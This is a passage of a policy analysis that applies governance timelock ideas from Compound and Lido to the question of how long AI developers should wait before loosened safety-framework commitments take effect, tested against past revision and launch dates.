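A delay that grows with opposition would spare uncontroversial changes a long wait. Suppose a rule set a base delay of 30 days, and each of four outside assessors could add 15 days by publishing a reasoned objection. A loosening with no objections would wait 30 days, one with two would wait 60, and one with four would wait 90. If 80% of loosenings drew no objections, 15% drew two and 5% drew four, the average wait would be 37.5 days. The longest delays would fall on the proposals most likely to be mistakes, for which a long delay is most likely to meet the break-even condition.

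The base period must still be long enough for the first objector to appear. Lido's three days would have run out before anyone publicly objected to Anthropic's security change. The delay also needs a cap, so that a hostile assessor cannot block a justified change indefinitely. Because assessors would not lock up money to object, requiring them to publish their reasons would be the main check on careless objections.

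Lido's Easy Track, a faster procedure for routine decisions, could be a model for handling changes that are hard to classify. A motion passes automatically after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO tokens object. Similarly, an AI developer that called a change a clarification could give one or two weeks' notice, with the full notice period applying if an assessor disagreed. Genuine clarifications could still take effect quickly, and the developer would no longer be the only one deciding what counts as a clarification.

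Compound's timelock also sets a deadline for using an approved change. Once the delay ends, someone has to run the change within a 14-day grace period, or it expires. A similar rule would help with a problem that arose in the case of Claude Opus 4, where a developer could publish loosenings long before it needed them and keep the permissions in reserve. Readers who accepted weaker monitoring for the models available in spring might not accept it for those released the following winter. Under such a rule, if a 30-day notice ended on March 31, the board would have to adopt the change by April 14 or give notice again.

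Expiry would not stop a developer from adopting every loosening promptly and using it much later. A stricter rule could cancel any permission the developer had not used within six months, but the developer would then have to publish which permissions each launch or training run used.

Expiry also leads to repeated notices, which opponents can tire of answering. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes how a large investor known as Humpy tried to move 92,000 COMP out of Compound's control in May 2024. Voters rejected the proposal by 710,978 to 95,865. When Humpy tried again in July, votes against fell to 578,664 and votes in favour rose to 118,530. A third attempt followed. A developer that republishes an expired proposal to loosen a commitment should therefore have to include the earlier objections and its answers to them, so that critics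 do not have to start again.

### Where the comparison fails

Compound's users can avoid a bad change by withdrawing their money. An AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor, but this would not protect them from a weapon someone built with the developer's model, and most of the people at risk may never have been customers. No notice period could be long enough for everyone who objects to avoid the risk. Its length has to be based on how long it takes to persuade the developer or get a government to act, which is much harder to estimate than how long withdrawals take.

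Lido can also measure opposition, because every objector has a known share of the deposits. No comparable count exists for the people exposed to an AI model, so a rule has to specify who can object and how much each objection counts. Lido's last step blocks a change until the objectors have left, so it would be a permanent veto if nobody could leave.

Enforcement also differs. In 2021, nobody at Compound could override the delay, and Leshner had to ask users to return the money. An AI developer could override its own notice period in an afternoon. That would be useful in a real emergency, but it makes the wait only as reliable as the developer's promise or the law behind it. If the rule exempted tightenings in advance, a developer would at least never have to break it to make a model safer.

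## Past framework changes tested against notices of 14 to 90 days

A notice period keeps the old text in force for a launch more often when the release gap, the number of days between a developer's successive major launches, is shorter. Between October 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made eight framework revisions that loosened or may have loosened a commitment. The old text would have governed the next major launch after five of these revisions with 30 days' notice, and after seven with 60 days' notice.

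### How often developers launch major models

The count below includes only major launches, meaning those that give anyone outside the company access to a new version of one of the developer's most capable lines. Models launched on the same day count as one launch, and cheaper lines, such as Anthropic's Sonnet, are left out. This definition adapts a rule from the research group Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI progress has sped up. That analysis used mainline numbered releases and left out minor variants.

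| Developer | Model | Launch | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | About 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 60 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Mid-April | About 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | About 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 12 |
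| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 45 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 39 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Part of a 133-day stretch |
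| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | The rest of that stretch |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 75 |

The median gap between launches is about 40 days for Anthropic and between 52 and 61 days for OpenAI, depending on GPT-5.6's exact launch date. Google DeepMind has only one dated launch, which is too few to calculate a median. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, but the rule excludes the company's lighter Flash line.

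The medians depend on the rule for counting launches. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI's median rises to between 67 and 75 days. A looser rule shortens the gaps. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) counts four models over a period in which the rule above counts three.

The line between a leading model and a cheaper one is also unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's frontier model and Sol its efficient model for everyday work, but Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that Sol nearly matches Astra on one coding benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work, although Fable is the higher line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos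 5.2 as one underlying model with different safeguards, so a developer could call them one launch or two.

The gaps between flagship releases have been shrinking since 2023. In the newsletter article *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted releases from seven developers together. On average, one appeared every 38 days in 2023, 29 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025. The first half of 2026 brought 23 releases, or one about every eight days. If the seven had launched equally often, each would have gone about 98 days between launches in 2025 and about 55 days in the first half of 2026. They did not, but 55 days is close to what the table shows.

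### What a notice covers on average

If a developer launches a model every *G* days and publishes a loosening on a random day, a notice of *N* days covers *N*/*G* launches on average. If launches are 60 days apart, a 30-day notice has a 50% chance of covering one, for an average of 0.5. A 90-day notice always covers one launch and has a 50% chance of covering a second, for an average of 1.5.

Real launches come at uneven intervals, but the formula still gives the right average if *G* is the mean gap instead of the median. The mean is 39 days for Anthropic and 57 for OpenAI.

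| Notice | Anthropic launches covered | OpenAI launches covered | Chance of covering at least one Anthropic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.36 | 0.25 | About a third |
| 30 days | 0.77 | 0.53 | About 63% |
| 60 days | 1.54 | 1.05 | About 95% |
| 90 days | 2.31 | 1.58 | 100% |

The last column is lower than the first when launches fall close together. A 30-day notice starting in late May 2026 would have covered the launches of both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while one starting in late December 2025 would have covered none.

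### Why planning defeats the average

Developers choose when to publish, so one that foresees the need for a loosening at least *N* days before a launch can give the full *N* days' notice without delaying the launch. If it foresees the need only *F* days ahead, where *F* is less than *N*, the launch is delayed by *N* − *F* days.

A notice period therefore mainly affects late changes. Lengthening it from 30 days to 60 also affects changes that a developer foresees 30 to 60 days ahead, but a careful developer could have published most of those earlier.

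Some needs for a framework change do arise late. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some early reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the models. A developer still changing a model so close to launch cannot know a month earlier exactly how the final version will perform in safety tests, so a notice period can delay an honest developer too.

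A notice rule could succeed even if no launch ever happened under the old text, by getting developers to publish changes earlier. Developers might then announce loosenings before they need them and hold them for later use. An expiry date would limit this.

### The revisions and the launches that followed

The next table applies the four notice lengths to actual revisions. "Yes" means the old text would still have covered the next major launch if the developer had kept its publication and launch dates. Publication and effective dates share a column because the public record shows no gap between them. Anthropic lists only effective dates, and OpenAI announced no separate effective date.

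| Revision | Direction | Published and in force | Next major launch | Days between | 14 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (uncertain) | Mixed, mostly loosening | October 15, 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About 130 | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic 2.1 | Mixed | March 31, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22 | 52 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI 2 | Mixed, mostly loosening | April 15, 2025 | o3, April 16 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
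| Anthropic 2.2 | Loosening | May 14, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 22 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (uncertain) | Unclear | September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About 55 | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Mixed, mainly loosening | February 24, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | 42 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.1 (uncertain) | Unclear | April 2, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 7 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
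| Google DeepMind 3.1 (uncertain) | Probably tightening | April 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 19, if Flash counts | 19 to 48 | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Tightening | April 29, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28 | 29 | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| Anthropic 3.3 | Mixed | May 26, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Mostly loosening | July 8, 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 24 | 16 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
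| Meta (uncertain) | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown | – | – | – | – | – |

Meta's row is nearly empty because METR's December 2025 list gives no version number or revision date for Meta's framework. The first row is uncertain because Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week after version 2.0 of its framework took effect, and it is unclear whether that was a major launch. Sonnet was Anthropic's leading line in 2024, but the upgraded model kept the old version number. If the release counts as a major launch, it would have fallen within all four notice periods.

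Without the tightening and the rows for Google DeepMind and Meta, eight revisions remain. The next launch would have stayed under the old text in four of them with a 14-day notice, in five with a 30-day notice, and in seven with either a 60-day or a 90-day notice.

A 14-day notice would be less effective in practice than it appears in this count. It falls two days short of covering version 3.4, and in the other cases a developer could have avoided it with a short delay. To launch Opus 4 under the new terms, Anthropic would have had to delay it by 6 days with a 14-day notice, compared with 22 days with a 30-day notice. OpenAI would have had to delay o3 by 13 days instead of 29.

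Extending the notice from 60 days to 90 would not have caught any more revisions, but it would have kept more launches under the old text. After version 3.4, a 30-day notice would have covered only Opus 5. A 60-day notice would have also covered Fable 5.1, and a 90-day notice would have added Opus 5.5. Each extra launch matters only if the loosened clause affects that model.

How much a developer loses from a long hold depends partly on how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A leading model held for 90 days would lose about three quarters of that lead.

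The short intervals in 2026 between Anthropic's policy revisions and its next major launches are about what chance would produce, so they are weak evidence that it timed the revisions to suit the launches. The next major launch came an average of 19 days after the five policy versions of 2026, compared with about 25 days after a random day between November 2025 and November 2026. With only five cases, that difference means little.

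The old text also might not have changed anything about the launch, even where the table has a "Yes". The clearest link is in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed a security standard that applied directly to the model it was about to release. For o3, the old text would probably have added only a rating for persuasion. For most of the other revisions, nothing public shows that the launch needed the new wording. The table therefore shows how often a notice could have mattered, which is an upper limit on how often it would have.

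### How long outsiders need

The other way to find a useful notice period is to look at how long people take to read a revision, find its faults and get an answer. Anthropic's policy provides three cases with usable dates.

| Revision | First detailed outside analysis | First related change or explanation in a later version |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Same day | 167 days |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 9 days | None in the 286 days before version 3.0 |
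| 3.0, February 2026 | 21 days at most | 37 days |

The 167 days end with version 2.1. In that version's changelog, Anthropic explained that it had dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. The figure measures how long the policy took to change, not how long Anthropic took to respond to criticism, since its employees had already answered other criticisms of version 2.0 on a forum.

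GovAI took at most 21 days to publish its analysis of version 3.0, since the article was already out when GovAI updated it on March 17. GovAI had noticed that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation. Anthropic also no longer promised a written case that it had reduced the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Outside readers can usefully raise omissions like these before a policy takes effect.

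GovAI's two authors also changed their view of the policy, reacting rather negatively at first and becoming more positive as they studied it. GovAI's March 17 update added Anthropic's commitment to match competitors' safeguards, which suggests that careful readers had at first overlooked or underplayed it. With a very short notice period, a developer might receive first reactions that reviewers would later revise.

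Mowshowitz took longer, publishing his discussion of the broken promises on April 1, 36 days after version 3.0 took effect. He scheduled his detailed reading of the new text for two days later. By then Anthropic had issued version 3.1.

Based on these dates, 14 days would have been enough for the first analysis of versions 2.0 and 2.2, but possibly not of version 3.0. Thirty days would have covered all three first analyses but not the correction of version 3.0, which took 37 days. A 45-day notice would have covered the correction too.

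These figures probably overstate the time outsiders need, because none of these readers had a deadline and Anthropic had no reason to hurry a correction to a text already in force. But they come from three revisions of the most closely watched policy in the industry, and a less prominent developer might wait much longer before anyone read its changes closely. The same few volunteers and institutes would also have to follow every other developer with a framework.

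Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the 30-day outside review of its Risk Reports before the Board and the Trust conduct their own reviews. If it applied that order to policy changes, the Board's reading time would be added to the 30 days.

### A fixed number of days or a launch

A notice period could instead end with an event, so that a loosening takes effect only after the next major model has shipped under the old text. This would prevent a developer from postponing a launch for a few weeks to use the weaker terms. In May 2025, Anthropic would have had to launch Opus 4, or another major model, under the old security standard before the weaker one could take effect.

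Shorter gaps between releases affect the two kinds of notice in opposite ways. If launches are evenly spaced *G* days apart, a notice that is published on a random day and ends at the next launch lasts *G*/2 days on average.

| Release gap | Launches covered by a fixed 30 days | Average length of a notice that ends at the next launch |
|---|---|---|
| 98 days | 0.31 | 49 days |
| 57 days | 0.53 | About 28 days |
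| 39 days | 0.77 | About 20 days |
| 14 days | 2.14 | 7 days |

As launches become more frequent, a fixed notice can delay more of them, while a launch-based notice, which always covers one launch, gives outsiders less time to read. A launch-based notice would have lasted one day after OpenAI's revision of April 2025 and two days after Anthropic's version 3.3. Only the outside analysis published on the day of the revision could have had any effect in that time.

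Version 3.3 also shows how a launch-based notice period can end too early. It redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026. A launch-based notice would have ended on May 28, when Opus 4.8 came out, so the new threshold would have applied twelve days later when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from its most capable line. A fixed 30-day notice would have kept the old threshold in force on both launch dates. A developer could deliberately exploit a launch-based rule by releasing a modest update before the model that needed the loosening.

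More frequent launches do not necessarily add up to more risk, because each may be a smaller step. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024. At that pace, the best score rises about 1.2 points during a 30-day notice and about 3.5 during a 90-day notice, regardless of the number of launches. For comparison, the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8 points. As long as the trend holds, a notice of a fixed number of days therefore covers a fairly steady amount of progress, while a notice counted in launches covers less as launches become more frequent.

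A launch-based notice also fails when launches stop. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Any loosening pending at the time could not have taken effect until the pause ended or Anthropic gave someone outside the company restricted access to a new model. Even a harmless change, such as a later deadline for a report, would have had to wait. Anthropic would also have had a reason to end the safety pause early so that it could start using its new text.

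A deadlock could also occur if a faulty test wrongly marks a developer's next model as dangerous and the old text forbids releasing it. The developer must correct the test before launching that model, but it can't correct the test until it launches a model. It could release a weaker model first, if it had one.

Combining the two rules avoids the worst of these results. A loosening might take effect after 30 days or after the next major launch, whichever is later, but no later than 90 days after publication. The revisions in the table would then have the following notice periods.

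| Revision | Ends at next launch | 30 days or next launch, at most 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | About 130 days | 90 days |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 52 days | 52 days |
| OpenAI 2 | 1 day | 30 days |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 8 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 42 days | 42 days |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 5 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 2 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 16 days | 30 days |

The combined rule would have left the next launch under the old text in seven of the eight cases, the same number as under a fixed 60-day notice, with an average wait of about 42 days. That count assumes Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept to their actual launch dates. A developer that needed the weaker terms could hold its model back until day 90, whereas under a fixed 60-day notice it would have to wait only until day 60. The combined rule is therefore stricter than the fixed notice when a launch depends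 on the loosening, and milder otherwise. Unlike a fixed period, it also needs an agreed definition of a major launch, and with models as close as Sol and Astra the developer could choose which launch to count.
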